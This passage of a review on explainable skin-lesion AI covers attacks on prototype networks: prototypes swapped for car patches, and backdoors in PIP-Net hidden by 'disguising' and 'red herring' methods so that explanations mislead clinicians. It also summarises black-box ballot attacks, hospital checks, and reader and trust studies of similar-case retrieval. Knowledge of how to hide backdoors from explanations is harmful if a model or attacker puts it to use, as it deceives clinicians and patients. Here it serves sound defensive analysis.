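In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of half the bird species and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. They had learned to use traces of compression that people can barely see, and the displayed prototypes did not show this. Randomly compressing half of the training images, regardless of species, closed most of the gap in accuracy. Skin archives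 combine photographs from many clinics, so the same problem could occur there if one clinic saved its files differently and contributed mostly one diagnosis.

### Replacing the prototypes with pieces of cars

Baniecki and Biecek altered the network itself. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise 200 bird species. They then replaced every prototype with the vector of a similar patch from a photograph of a car and briefly retrained the network.

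The best version's accuracy fell from 87.2% with bird prototypes to 85.7% with car prototypes. Two other versions fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. The explanations based on car prototypes were absurd. The network recognised one seabird mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Elsewhere it matched blue feathers to blue paintwork and black wings to black car doors.

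These explanations were still faithful in the narrow sense that the comparisons with car parts determined the answer. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks only look interpretable.

That goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. One of their networks had 2,000 prototypes, and similarities to that many reference points can probably determine a bird's vector whatever the points are, much as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map. A skin model with 18 prototypes, like the one Correia and colleagues built, might lose much more accuracy if someone replaced them. But the experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

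A more worrying test took its prototypes from bird species that the network had not been trained to recognise. The best version was 85.6% accurate, and its explanations still showed birds. In a skin model, the equivalent might be patches from lesions with other diagnoses, which clinicians would find much harder to recognise as wrong than a headlight. This attack relies on the projection step that ties prototypes to training patches. PIP-Net has no such step, so Baniecki and Biecek attacked it in another way.

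### Backdoors in a skin-lesion model

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a certain mark. The model works normally on other images, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek put backdoors into PIP-Nets they trained on ISIC 2019, using small marks in a corner of the image. The attacker in their experiment had full access to the model and its training data.

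A prototype network's explanation might expose a backdoor by pointing to the mark that triggers it. Two attacks are designed to prevent this. The *disguising* attack trains the network to show nearly the same prototypes with the mark as without it. The *red herring* attack lets the prototypes change, so that the ones shown are false evidence for the new answer.

| Attack and underlying network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after, unmarked images (%) | Marked images whose answer changed (%) |
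|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising, ResNet-18 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 87.8 |
| Disguising, ResNet-50 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| Disguising, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Red herring, ResNet-18 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Red herring, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 90.5 |
| Red herring, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6 | 87.6 | 97.3 |

A hospital that knew a model's earlier accuracy might notice a drop of 4.8 points, but it could not notice a drop of 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate of the three networks and the easiest to attack.

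Baniecki and Biecek counted only naevi as benign and put every other class under "malignant", including benign keratoses. Some of the changed answers would therefore not have been changes between cancer and a harmless lesion.

The manipulation can't be completely hidden, because PIP-Net's diagnosis can't change unless at least one presence score does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calf lesion's blue-grey edge adds 3.6 points to the malignant score and two patches of regular pigment network together add 2.4 to the benign score. Someone adds the mark, and PIP-Net now detects one more benign prototype, worth 2 points. The benign score rises to 4.4, and the diagnosis changes to benign. The clinician would see the three original comparisons and a fourth that looks just as reasonable, with its box far from the mark. In one published example, a single plausible prototype similarly causes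 most of the change.

A red herring could replace the blue-grey comparison with several naevus patches. This display is further from the original, but a clinician would normally have no original to compare it with, and would see only a diagnosis of "benign" and convincing evidence for it.

Baniecki and Biecek also measured how far the prototype scores moved from those of the original model. Averaged over skin images and bone X-rays, the scores moved about 1.3 times as far for marked images as for unmarked ones in the disguising attack, and 26 times as far in the red herring. These figures compare distances between lists of scores. No clinicians looked at the displays, so it is unknown how many would have been deceived. Some attacks failed visibly, because with certain marks or corners the answer stayed the same or the network highlighted the mark as a reason.

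Looking through all the prototypes would not expose this kind of backdoor, though it could have exposed the coloured patches in the ISIC images. Developers would choose the example patches for each prototype from a collection without marked images, so all 70 prototypes in one backdoored skin model could be displayed without the mark appearing in any of them.

### Bird photographs accepted as skin lesions

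Baniecki and Biecek also gave bird photographs to PIP-Net models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, to test whether the models would abstain from unfamiliar images as designed. The models treated about 65% of the bird photographs as familiar, even with more favourable cutoffs than PIP-Net's developers had proposed, and never abstained from a decision.

This contradicts the developers' results, which Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce. The earlier skin study published no code, so Baniecki and Biecek trained their models with the general PIP-Net procedure, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a hospital can't assume that a PIP-Net will reject kinds of images that were absent from its training data. A Merkel cell carcinoma looks far more like the training images than a sparrow does, so it would presumably be harder to reject.

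### How realistic the threat is

To alter a single image, an attacker needs access to it before it is classified. The attacks by Zheng and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues also required access to the network's inner workings, but not every attack does. *eXIAA* (2025) describes one that changes the explanation but keeps the prediction, without access to the model's weights, although it was not designed specifically for prototype networks.

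*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker could only submit images and see the classifier's answers. The eight classifiers, two of which were ProtoPNets, decided whether the bubble beside a candidate's name on a ballot was filled or blank. Some researchers had hoped that models like ProtoPNet would be harder to fool, because an attacker would also have to manipulate the explanation.

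The ProtoPNets were about as easy to fool as ordinary networks, judged by accuracy alone. Under one attack that used only the networks' answers, both ProtoPNets classified 50% of the altered images correctly, compared with 27% and 50% for ordinary networks of the same types. Half of the images showed filled bubbles, so 50% is no better than giving the same answer every time. Under another attack, which changed a single pixel, the ordinary networks made no mistakes and the ProtoPNets got about half wrong. Acharya and colleagues did not examine the explanations, so the altered images might have produced prototypes that looked wrong to a person.

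Printing and scanning the ballots defeated most of the attacks. Both ProtoPNets then classified at least 99% of images correctly under all five attacks that relied on repeated queries, though one attack of another type still reduced their accuracy to 69% and 76%. A dermoscopic image usually goes from camera to classifier as a file, so someone who can edit the file would avoid this obstacle, but a mark drawn on the patient's skin would have to survive changes in lighting, angle and focus.

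Replacing prototypes or adding a backdoor takes much more access. The attacker could be an employee of the developer, a contractor, or someone who distributes a ready-made model for others to adapt. Contributing bad images to a public archive might be enough for a crude backdoor. But Baniecki and Biecek hid theirs by changing both the training data and the training procedure, and an outside contributor could not change the procedure. Somebody would also have to add the mark that triggers the backdoor to the targeted patients' images later.

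Researchers most often mention money as the motive. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying, which would give doctors a reason to manipulate the algorithm into confirming diagnoses and insurers a reason to manipulate it into rejecting them. A company testing a drug could profit from manipulating an algorithm that judged whether patients had improved. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) also mentions insurance fraud. These scenarios are hypothetical.

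The technical part of the scenario is easier to believe. Finlayson and colleagues built a melanoma classifier from ISIC images, along with two classifiers for other diseases. They report that attacks succeeded against all three, with and without access to the model. They add that tampering is hard to detect in borderline cases, where experts already disagree about the right answer.

But a dishonest dermatologist who wanted to bill for more excisions would have simpler methods. They could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, although Finlayson and colleagues argue that skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap, whereas an altered photograph would still match the patient. The dermatologist could also draw on the skin in violet ink, which requires no technical skill and raised a commercial network's melanoma scores in the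 study by Winkler and colleagues. In this kind of fraud, the clinician is the attacker and the false explanation deceives the insurer's reviewer.

In an ordinary clinic that uses the model only for advice, errors seem more likely to come from shortcuts the model learned by accident than from sabotage. Deliberate manipulation becomes more plausible if the model's answer determines a payment or replaces a doctor's examination.

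### Whether named concepts are safer

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models where security matters. Such a model first predicts a list of named features, such as "blue-grey area: present", and then derives the diagnosis from the list. An attacker can't replace "blue-grey area" with a headlight, because people fixed the meaning of each entry when they labelled the training images. A clinician can also check each entry against the lesion, whereas a prototype's meaning is open to interpretation.

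They tested none of this. They also wrote that nobody had yet studied backdoors in concept models, but Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had done so in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. Lai and Yang's team tampered with the concept labels and classes of some training images in a bird dataset with 116 concepts. When they altered 10% of the images, the backdoor worked in 93% of cases and accuracy on clean images fell from 80.7% to 75.5%. When they altered 2%, it worked in 78% of cases and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On a dataset of other animals, the highest success rate was 65%.

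However, Lai and colleagues activated the backdoor by directly changing 20 entries in the model's concept list. They acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't do this and would need to alter the photograph so that the model predicted those 20 concepts. The 93% is therefore an upper estimate of what an attacker could achieve with an image, and it can't be compared with the rates for PIP-Net.

Three computer-vision experts also tried to pick out the 30 tampered concept lists in a set of 60. Their F1 scores were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of tampered lists they found with the share of the lists they flagged that were tampered. Flagging every list would have scored 0.67, so even the best expert did no better than that.

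Few people would check 116 entries about a bird, but a dermoscopy model could use a list as short as the seven-point checklist. A dermatologist could compare all seven entries with the lesion. The argument for concept models is therefore stronger for skin than these results suggest, but it depends on the clinician checking the entries. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a technical defence against the same kind of attack.

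### What a hospital or regulator could check

The experiments suggest several checks, none of which would catch everything.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the installed model file with the one that passed testing | Tampering after the tests | Tampering during development |
| Trace each prototype to its source image and recompute its vector | Replaced prototypes | Backdoors |
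| Cover the area around the lesion and run the model again | Marks near the edge of the image | Marks on the lesion |
| Submit birds, X-rays and diagnoses missing from the archive | Failure to reject unfamiliar images | Deliberate attacks |
| Run the same images through an unrelated model | A backdoor in one of the models | Alterations that fool both |

A hospital's technical staff could compare the files in minutes, using a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. Tracing the prototypes requires the training images and access to the network's vectors, which a regulator could demand from the developer. Tracing works for ProtoPNet but not for PIP-Net, whose prototypes have no single source patch.

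Covering the area around the lesion is useful because the tester doesn't need to know what the mark looks like. A tester who pasted random marks into images would probably miss the right one. The test has to use images from the clinic's daily work, since the archive may contain no marked ones. A changed diagnosis would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove tampering, because the skin around an actinic keratosis is a real sign of the disease.

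A second model from a different developer is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Acharya and colleagues tested a related defence on ballots that required two dissimilar models to agree on the answer, and it withstood nearly every attack they tried. But ballots are easy to read, whereas two skin classifiers would often disagree about difficult lesions even if neither had a backdoor. A hospital could limit the extra work by reviewing only the lesions that one model called benign and the other malignant.

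Making the network more stable would address attacks on single images. Zheng and colleagues proposed either adversarial training or a limit on how far the vector can move when the image changes slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues have shown how much adversarial training can reduce accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) takes up the limit on vector movement. Before relying on either method, a regulator could ask an independent laboratory to repeat Hoffmann and colleagues' attack on the finished skin model, and require the developer to publish how often the attack moved a prototype and how accurate the model is.

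## Reader studies: diagnostic accuracy with and without similar cases

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with and without assistance. Pham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 such studies, covering 67,700 diagnoses, in which algorithmic support improved both sensitivity and specificity, most of all for clinicians who were not dermatologists. There is much less evidence about showing clinicians similar cases. It comes mainly from two experiments, one of which found no benefit and the other a very large one.

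### Two experiments with opposite results

Tschandl and colleagues ran the larger experiment in 2019 and early 2020, on an online platform that presents skin diagnosis as a game. The 302 participants included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They diagnosed images in batches of 28, with four images of each of the seven HAM10000 diagnoses, first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

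- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar cases retrieved from HAM10000
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

The network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain 11.5 to 15.2 points). The earlier readers' choices also helped. Neither similar cases nor the probability of malignancy improved accuracy. The malignancy result is unsurprising, because only the exact diagnosis counted as correct and a reader can't tell from "84% malignant" which cancer it is.

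Readers took an average of 16.5 seconds per lesion with similar cases and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, a difference of more than five minutes over a batch of 28 lesions. They could enlarge the retrieved images but enlarged few, and fewer as they kept using the system.

Gassner and colleagues recruited nine readers from the dermatology clinic of the University Hospital Zurich. One was an expert with more than 25 years' experience, and the other eight were residents with one to five years. Each diagnosed 100 images from HAM10000 and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six closest archive images displayed alongside. A coloured edge on each archive image showed its diagnosis.

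| | Tschandl and colleagues | Gassner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 302, from 41 countries | 9, from one hospital |
| Amount of data | 13,428 ratings over four kinds of support | 900 diagnoses without cases and 900 with them |
| Mix of test images | Equal numbers of seven diagnoses | Almost 80% naevi |
| Similar cases shown | The four closest of every diagnosis | The six closest, whatever their diagnosis |
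| Effect of similar cases on accuracy | No improvement | From 62.2% to 84.9% |

In the Zurich study, readers corrected 224 of their 340 errors and changed 20 of their 560 correct answers to wrong ones. Average confidence rose from 3.11 to 3.86.

### Whether readers could see which diagnosis the system favoured

Both systems ranked archive images by cosine similarity, but they differed in which of the ranked images they showed. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

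Suppose a clinician looks up the hypothetical patient's calf lesion on each system. On the Zurich display, the six closest images might be five melanomas and a naevus. The clinician can count the coloured edges and conclude that the system favours melanoma without looking closely at any picture. The online platform would show 28 small images, four for each of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and naevus. Every lesion gets the same set of labels, so counting them doesn't help. To benefit from the images, the clinician has to compare the calf lesion with them and decide which group it resembles most.

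The online display therefore comes closer to a pure test of the pictures, and the pictures didn't help. The Zurich display combined pictures with a vote, and the vote was very good. The majority label among the six images was right for 86% to 93% of each reader's lesions. (Gassner and colleagues give the average as 89.2%, although the nine figures they list average 89.8%.)

| Reader | Accuracy without cases (%) | Accuracy with cases (%) | Accuracy of the majority label (%) |
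|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 85 | 92 | 89 |
| Resident 3 | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| Resident 5 | 66 | 83 | 86 |
| Resident 6 | 65 | 79 | 92 |
| Resident 4 | 62 | 88 | 89 |
| Resident 2 | 60 | 74 | 89 |
| Resident 7 | 60 | 89 | 93 |
| Resident 1 | 44 | 84 | 90 |
| Resident 8 | 38 | 79 | 88 |

Seven of the nine readers would have done better by copying the majority label every time. The least accurate readers improved most, as would be expected if they were relying on the labels. Resident 1 went from 44% to 84% in about a day, and is very unlikely to have learned that much dermoscopy so quickly.

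However, the readers sometimes rejected the majority label when it was correct. Their final answers included 136 errors, and the majority label was wrong for only 90 to 100 of the images. Even if they got every one of those images wrong, they must also have rejected a correct majority label about 40 times. Resident 6 scored 13 points below the majority label. The pictures may have misled these readers or failed to persuade them, or the readers may have paid little attention to the display.

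The dermatologist and Resident 3 did better than the vote. They may have looked at the pictures of the similar cases, seen when the resemblance was poor and overruled the labels. But a reader could also beat the vote without looking at those pictures, by following it except when sure of a different answer. Tschandl and colleagues showed that combining two opinions can be more accurate than using either alone. The majority opinion of small groups of readers was right for 73.7% of images and the network for 76.9%. Averaging the groups' opinions with the network's probabilities, without comparing any pictures, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

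### How much a label achieves alone

The results for probabilities indicate how accurate readers can be with a label and no pictures. In the online experiment, seeing the network's probabilities raised readers' accuracy to 77.0%, about the same as the 77.7% the network achieved alone. The network's figure is an average across the seven diagnoses, which is the appropriate comparison because the batches contained equal numbers of each. When readers changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the one the network ranked first.

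Yan and colleagues found much the same when they tested their foundation model, PanDerm, with 41 clinicians. Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% when the clinicians saw the model's probabilities, and the model alone scored 81%. The gain was 17 percentage points for the least competent clinicians, 12 for the middle group and 6 for the most competent. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 69% to 83%.

The gain in Zurich was larger, at 22.7 points, but the label there was also more accurate, at about 89%. Readers' final accuracy was several points below the label's, as it would be if they had followed the label most of the time. The pictures may therefore have added nothing, or they may have helped a good deal, for example by showing readers when to trust a label. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because no reader saw the labels without the pictures.

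The confidence ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Average confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct diagnoses but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones, so the ratings distinguished correct diagnoses from wrong ones better than before. Readers might have produced this change by judging how well the pictures matched. They could also have produced it by only counting labels, because six naevi out of six are more convincing than four out of six, and presumably more often right.

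If the accuracy gain comes entirely from the label and not the pictures, a clinic could show the label alone and save about 12 seconds per lesion. The clinic would also have no reason to think that showing similar cases lets clinicians check the system's answer, which was a main argument for showing them.

### Other reasons the results might differ

The online platform was designed mainly for phones and tablets, and 28 lesions don't fit on a phone at a size that shows a faint pigment network. Readers rarely enlarged the pictures, so they usually can't have compared them in detail. The Zurich readers could use high-quality screens and had only six pictures to look at. The online experiment is good evidence that a crowded display on a small screen doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about whether careful comparison with a few cases does. Tschandl and colleagues say that another form of retrieval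 might work.

In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a blog post about the experiment, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler blame mental laziness for the readers' declining interest in the similar cases. A kinder explanation is that the readers noticed the cases weren't improving their accuracy and sensibly ignored them to save time.

The two groups of readers also differed. The online readers had volunteered for a game in which this unfamiliar tool was one of several they used in turn. The Zurich readers worked at the hospital where the tool was developed, and they knew that the second round tested it. They may have tried harder in that round or been more inclined to accept what the tool showed them.

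Retrieval quality may explain some of the difference, since the Zurich system used a newer network and an extra training stage. But better retrieval could have had only a limited effect on the online display, which showed four images of every diagnosis, including the right one, for each lesion. It would have made the images of the wrong diagnoses resemble the lesion more closely, as well as those of the right one.

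### Weaknesses of the Zurich study

Every reader diagnosed the same 100 lesions twice, first unaided and then with similar cases a day later. No control group repeated the task without the cases, so the measured gain includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two rounds. Turning the pictures upside down for the second round wouldn't stop readers from recognising an unusual lesion, and they might also have thought about the difficult ones overnight.

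Practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 22.7 points. Readers in the online experiment also answered first without help and then again with it, and they didn't improve when the help consisted of similar cases or a probability of malignancy. This suggests that a second look adds little by itself, but the comparison is rough because the online readers gave both answers within the same test, while the Zurich readers had a day in between.

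Learning during the second round is harder to rule out. Each reader saw six labelled images for each of 100 lesions, up to 600 different examples in all. After the first fifty lesions, a reader might have diagnosed the remaining fifty better even without seeing more similar cases. Similar cases would then have a real benefit as teaching material, but a clinic could get the same benefit from a training course.

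Another problem is that almost 80% of the test images showed naevi. A reader who answered "naevus" every time would have scored almost 80%, far more than the 62.2% that these readers averaged unaided. They had expected too many cancers. They mistook 171 other lesions for melanoma in the first round, including 144 naevi, but only 81 in the second, including 65 naevi. Nearly a quarter of the naevus diagnoses changed from wrong to right. That would be about 170 images, and so most of the overall improvement. Because the display is usually full of naevi, readers can learn from it, among other things, that naevi are common in this test, which they could have learned from a sentence in the instructions.

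A shift towards "naevus" can't fully explain the result, though, because it would have made readers miss more melanomas, but misses fell from 21 to 14 out of 64. Since both kinds of error went down, the readers must have become better at telling melanomas from other lesions, whether through the pictures or the labels.

The melanoma sample is too small to show how much readers improved. Each reader saw about seven melanomas, and Gassner and colleagues don't report how many diagnoses changed in each direction. If readers had corrected ten misses and added three new ones, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. After improving, readers still missed 22% of the melanomas.

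Gassner and colleagues take the small number of answers that changed from right to wrong, 20 against 224 corrections, as a sign that the system doesn't lead users into confident mistakes. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new answer agreed with the majority label. But the majority label was wrong for only about a tenth of the images, and the readers may already have been wrong about many of those, so the system had few chances to mislead anyone. Measuring that risk requires advice that is wrong much more often, which Tschandl and colleagues tested in a separate experiment. The other eight new answers went against the majority label and could be ordinary wavering. A control group that diagnosed the same lesions twice without the system would have shown how many answers change anyway.

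Readers never saw the saliency maps, so the study doesn't show whether seeing them helps. It also doesn't show whether saliency-enhanced retrieval helps clinicians more than plain retrieval, because all nine readers used the enhanced version. Gassner and colleagues expect the maps to make users more willing to accept the system, but they didn't test this.

The cases and the test lesions also came from the same archive, so the gain could be smaller in a clinic with different cameras or for diseases outside the seven classes.

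### Reference images chosen by diagnosis

Some tools predict a list of possible conditions and then illustrate each one with standard pictures from an atlas or textbook. The result resembles a comparison with similar cases, but two patients with the same predicted condition would see the same pictures, however different their skin looked.

Jain, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, studied a tool meant to help primary care physicians and nurse practitioners diagnose skin conditions more accurately. The tool showed atlas images alongside its predictions. Although the study is sometimes cited in discussions of similar cases, it can't establish whether they work, because a physician who had not thought of a condition might recognise it from its name in the list of predictions, with or without a picture.

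*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes an online experiment by Google with 2,345 members of the public. Participants read about a patient's skin problem, looked at the photographs and imagined that the problem was their own. Researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first used ordinary tools such as a web search. The second used a prototype that displayed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook images and descriptions. The third used the same prototype, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists, as if the AI were always right.

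| Group | Participants who named a correct condition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search tools | 8% |
| AI's list of conditions | 23% |
| Dermatologists' list of conditions | 36% |

Part of the gain from the AI came from people being more willing to answer. About 62% of those who used the AI named a condition, compared with 41% of those who used ordinary tools. Among the people who named one, roughly 37% were right with the AI and 20% without it.

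The difference between 23% and 36% is the most relevant result for similar cases. Both groups saw the same kind of screen and pictures, but the group with the better list did much better. Case comparisons would probably also work better with more accurate labels, even if they looked the same, so we can learn little about one retrieval system from a good result for another until we know how accurate each system's labels are.

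Even with the dermatologists' list, almost two-thirds of participants failed to name a correct condition. These were laypeople, and a dermatologist would presumably learn more from a textbook picture. In a related study of 110 people with skin problems, Sayres and Liu report that participants relied heavily on matching the textbook pictures to their own skin, though this doesn't mean they matched them well.

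Naming the condition also didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Participants with the AI's list were no better than those with ordinary tools at choosing a suitable next step, such as home treatment or an urgent appointment. The AI group was slightly more likely to choose a step less urgent than a dermatologist would advise (30% compared with 27%).

### Prototype networks

Brief searches of arXiv and PubMed found no reader study in which dermatologists diagnosed lesions with a prototype network. Searches for clinician studies from 2025 and 2026 that used retrieved skin images also found none. The closest match was *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), a user study of a model that explains its predictions with both prototypes and named attributes. The study focused on how much participants trusted the model's output, and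 the most worrying results concern the model's wrong predictions.

Neither retrieval experiment can replace the missing study. A prototype network states its diagnosis outright, so the label is even easier to follow than the coloured edges in Zurich. The pictures are harder to use, because dermatologists are familiar with whole lesions but have to work out what a match to a prototype patch is based on. The PIP-Net that Nauta and colleagues trained on skin images displayed about 14 patches per lesion, half the number of pictures that the online readers largely ignored.

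A prototype display could also do better than retrieved cases because it directs attention to a particular place, such as the blue-grey edge of the calf lesion, that an inexperienced clinician might have overlooked. This advantage is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### An experiment that would separate the cases from the label

To learn what similar cases contribute, researchers need to show some readers the labels without the pictures. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) made a similar comparison for another kind of explanation, in a three-phase study that 116 of the 120 recruited clinicians completed. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), clinicians first diagnosed lesions without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis and its general error rates, and finally with an explanation in words and heat maps as well. The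 difference between the last two phases reflects the effect of adding the explanation, but practice could account for some of it, because all the clinicians went through the phases in the same order with the same lesions.

A test of similar cases could use four conditions. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| What the reader sees beside the lesion | Accuracy | What the change from the row above measures |
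|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | |
| The labels of the six closest cases, without pictures | 77% | The labels |
| The same six labels, each with a random archive image of that diagnosis | 78% | Having any pictures of those diseases |
| The six closest cases with their labels | 80% | The resemblance to this lesion |

The third condition works like a placebo. If the closest cases to the calf lesion were five melanomas and a naevus, the reader would see five melanomas and a naevus picked at random, so the vote would be the same and only the resemblance would be missing. With these invented results, an experiment that compared only the top and bottom rows, as the Zurich study did, would show a 16-point gain from similar cases, but only 2 of those points would come from their resemblance to the patient's lesion.

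Each reader should see each lesion only once, in a random order, so that memory can't help. Different readers should see the same lesion under different conditions, because lesions vary so much in difficulty. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists also make more mistakes on the images that neural networks misclassify, some of which were of inadequate quality. If one condition got more of those images, both the labels and the readers' diagnoses would be less accurate there, and the condition would look less useful than it was.

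Readers should diagnose some lesions without help near both the beginning and the end of the study. If they improve on these lesions, the similar cases have taught them something that lasts without the display. Researchers should also tell all readers how common each diagnosis is in the test, so that no study condition has an advantage merely because it reveals those frequencies.

The experiment would need about 2,900 diagnoses per condition, or 11,700 in all, to detect a difference between 77% and 80% accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 78% and 80% would take about 6,500 per condition. These figures treat every diagnosis as independent, which is optimistic because one reader's answers tend to resemble each other. But Tschandl and colleagues collected 13,428 ratings online, so an experiment to detect the three-point difference is feasible.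 Detecting a three-point change in the share of melanomas caught would take roughly as many diagnoses of melanomas alone, and the Zurich study had 64 melanomas.

Besides accuracy, the experiment should record the time taken and whether the reader would remove the lesion, monitor it or leave it alone. Tschandl and colleagues recorded such decisions in a smaller test, in which doctors reconsidered lesions they had earlier treated in person. After seeing the network's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. Similar cases might also change these decisions without changing the diagnosis, for example by reminding a doctor how harmless an early melanoma can look.

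An experiment on images would not show how clinicians perform with patients present. Randomised trials can test this. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites one by Han and colleagues, with a proper control group, in which accuracy was 53.9% with AI and 43.8% without. A trial of similar cases would need a third group that received only the AI's label.

The same design, with one change, would work for a prototype network. In the placebo condition, the screen would show the network's actual diagnosis, similarity scores and boxes on the lesion, but with each prototype patch replaced by a random patch from another lesion with the same diagnosis. If clinicians were just as accurate with the swapped patches, the network's particular comparisons would not be what helped them.

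## What clinicians report about trust, in surveys and in use

Researchers can ask users how much they trust a system or how confident they are in its answer, instead of measuring accuracy. Ratings are quick to collect, and they matter because doctors are unlikely to use a tool they distrust. But most people who have rated case comparisons of skin lesions were students or members of the public, and the largest survey of clinicians tested a different kind of explanation.

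### Students with retrieved cases

Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins (2018), in *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images*, recruited 16 graduate students as stand-ins for medical students and doctors. After a ten-minute tutorial, each student sorted dermoscopic images into four diagnoses, 20 unaided and 20 with the 15 most similar archive images shown alongside. The order was random so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

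With the similar cases, students' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9%, and their average confidence rose from 3.47 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose more for correct answers (from 71.6% to 78.2% of the maximum) than for wrong ones (from 67.2% to 69.7%). A confident student was therefore somewhat more likely to be right than before. Gassner and colleagues found the same pattern among their nine readers in Zurich.

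The students did worse on seborrhoeic keratosis, where correct answers fell from 29 to 19 out of 80. The drop was not statistically significant, but Sadeghi and colleagues plausibly suggest that it happened because the archive held too few images of this condition to supply good matches.

The effect on trust is unclear. Eleven of the students had searched for medical images before, and they rated their trust in what they had found at 54.5% on average. After the experiment, they rated their trust in the retrieved cases at 59.3%. Eleven people are too few to detect a difference of that size (p = 0.65). The study also compared the tool with the students' own past searches, so it doesn't show whether seeing similar cases changed their trust in a diagnosis. Sadeghi and colleagues think trust may grow with experience of the tool and with published evidence.

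A master's thesis from the same project (SadeghiSheikhTabaghi, 2018) reports that retrieved cases also made 34 non-medical users more accurate and confident. Some of them may have been the same students, so the two results may not be independent.

### A survey on synthetic lesions

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, surveyed 156 people online about the exemplars and counter-exemplars that ABELE generates. About 27% had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten questions, each with four tasks:

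1. Choose between two diagnoses for an unlabelled lesion, using two exemplars and two counter-exemplars as a guide.
2. Look at a lesion with the classifier's diagnosis and rate confidence in that diagnosis from 0 to 100.
3. Look at the same lesion and diagnosis with ABELE's explanation added, and rate confidence again.
4. Rate how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars helped, and how far to trust them.

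In the first task, participants chose the right diagnosis 82.0% of the time. Those with medical training scored 91.3% and the others 78.7%. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations helped, but nobody did the task without them. Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, and some of the pairs may have been easy to tell apart after the survey's short introduction to skin lesions.

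In one of the ten questions, Metta and colleagues deliberately gave a wrong diagnosis, with matching exemplars and counter-exemplars. The table shows average confidence in the classifier's diagnosis. The survey included experts, beginners and unskilled people, but the figures for each question divide them only into experts and non-experts.

| Average confidence (0 to 100) | Experts, before explanation | Experts, after | Non-experts, before explanation | Non-experts, after |
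|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct diagnoses | 73.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| One wrong diagnosis | 39.2 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

Over all ten questions, confidence rose from 67.7 to 77.1. It rose most for the wrong diagnosis, by about 22 points in both groups. Low ratings have more room to rise, and a single lesion can't establish a general pattern. Still, the non-experts ended up about as confident in the wrong diagnosis as in the average correct one.

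Metta and colleagues write that explanations increased trust more among experts, but the average rise across the ten questions was 9.0 points for experts and 9.5 for non-experts. The expert averages also seem to come from very few people. For the wrong diagnosis, the average rating before the explanation was 39.2 for experts, 54.4 for non-experts and 53.1 for everyone, which is possible only if experts gave about 9% of the answers. All 20 published averages for experts are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people gave whole-number ratings, and a larger group would almost never produce this pattern. Participants could skip questions, so probably only five experts, and perhaps 60 people in all, rated each lesion.

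Participants also rated each diagnosis twice in quick succession, with only an explanation added in between. Many would have guessed that the researchers hoped for a higher second rating. Showing a control group random lesion images at the third task would have helped measure how much of the rise came from ABELE's images in particular.

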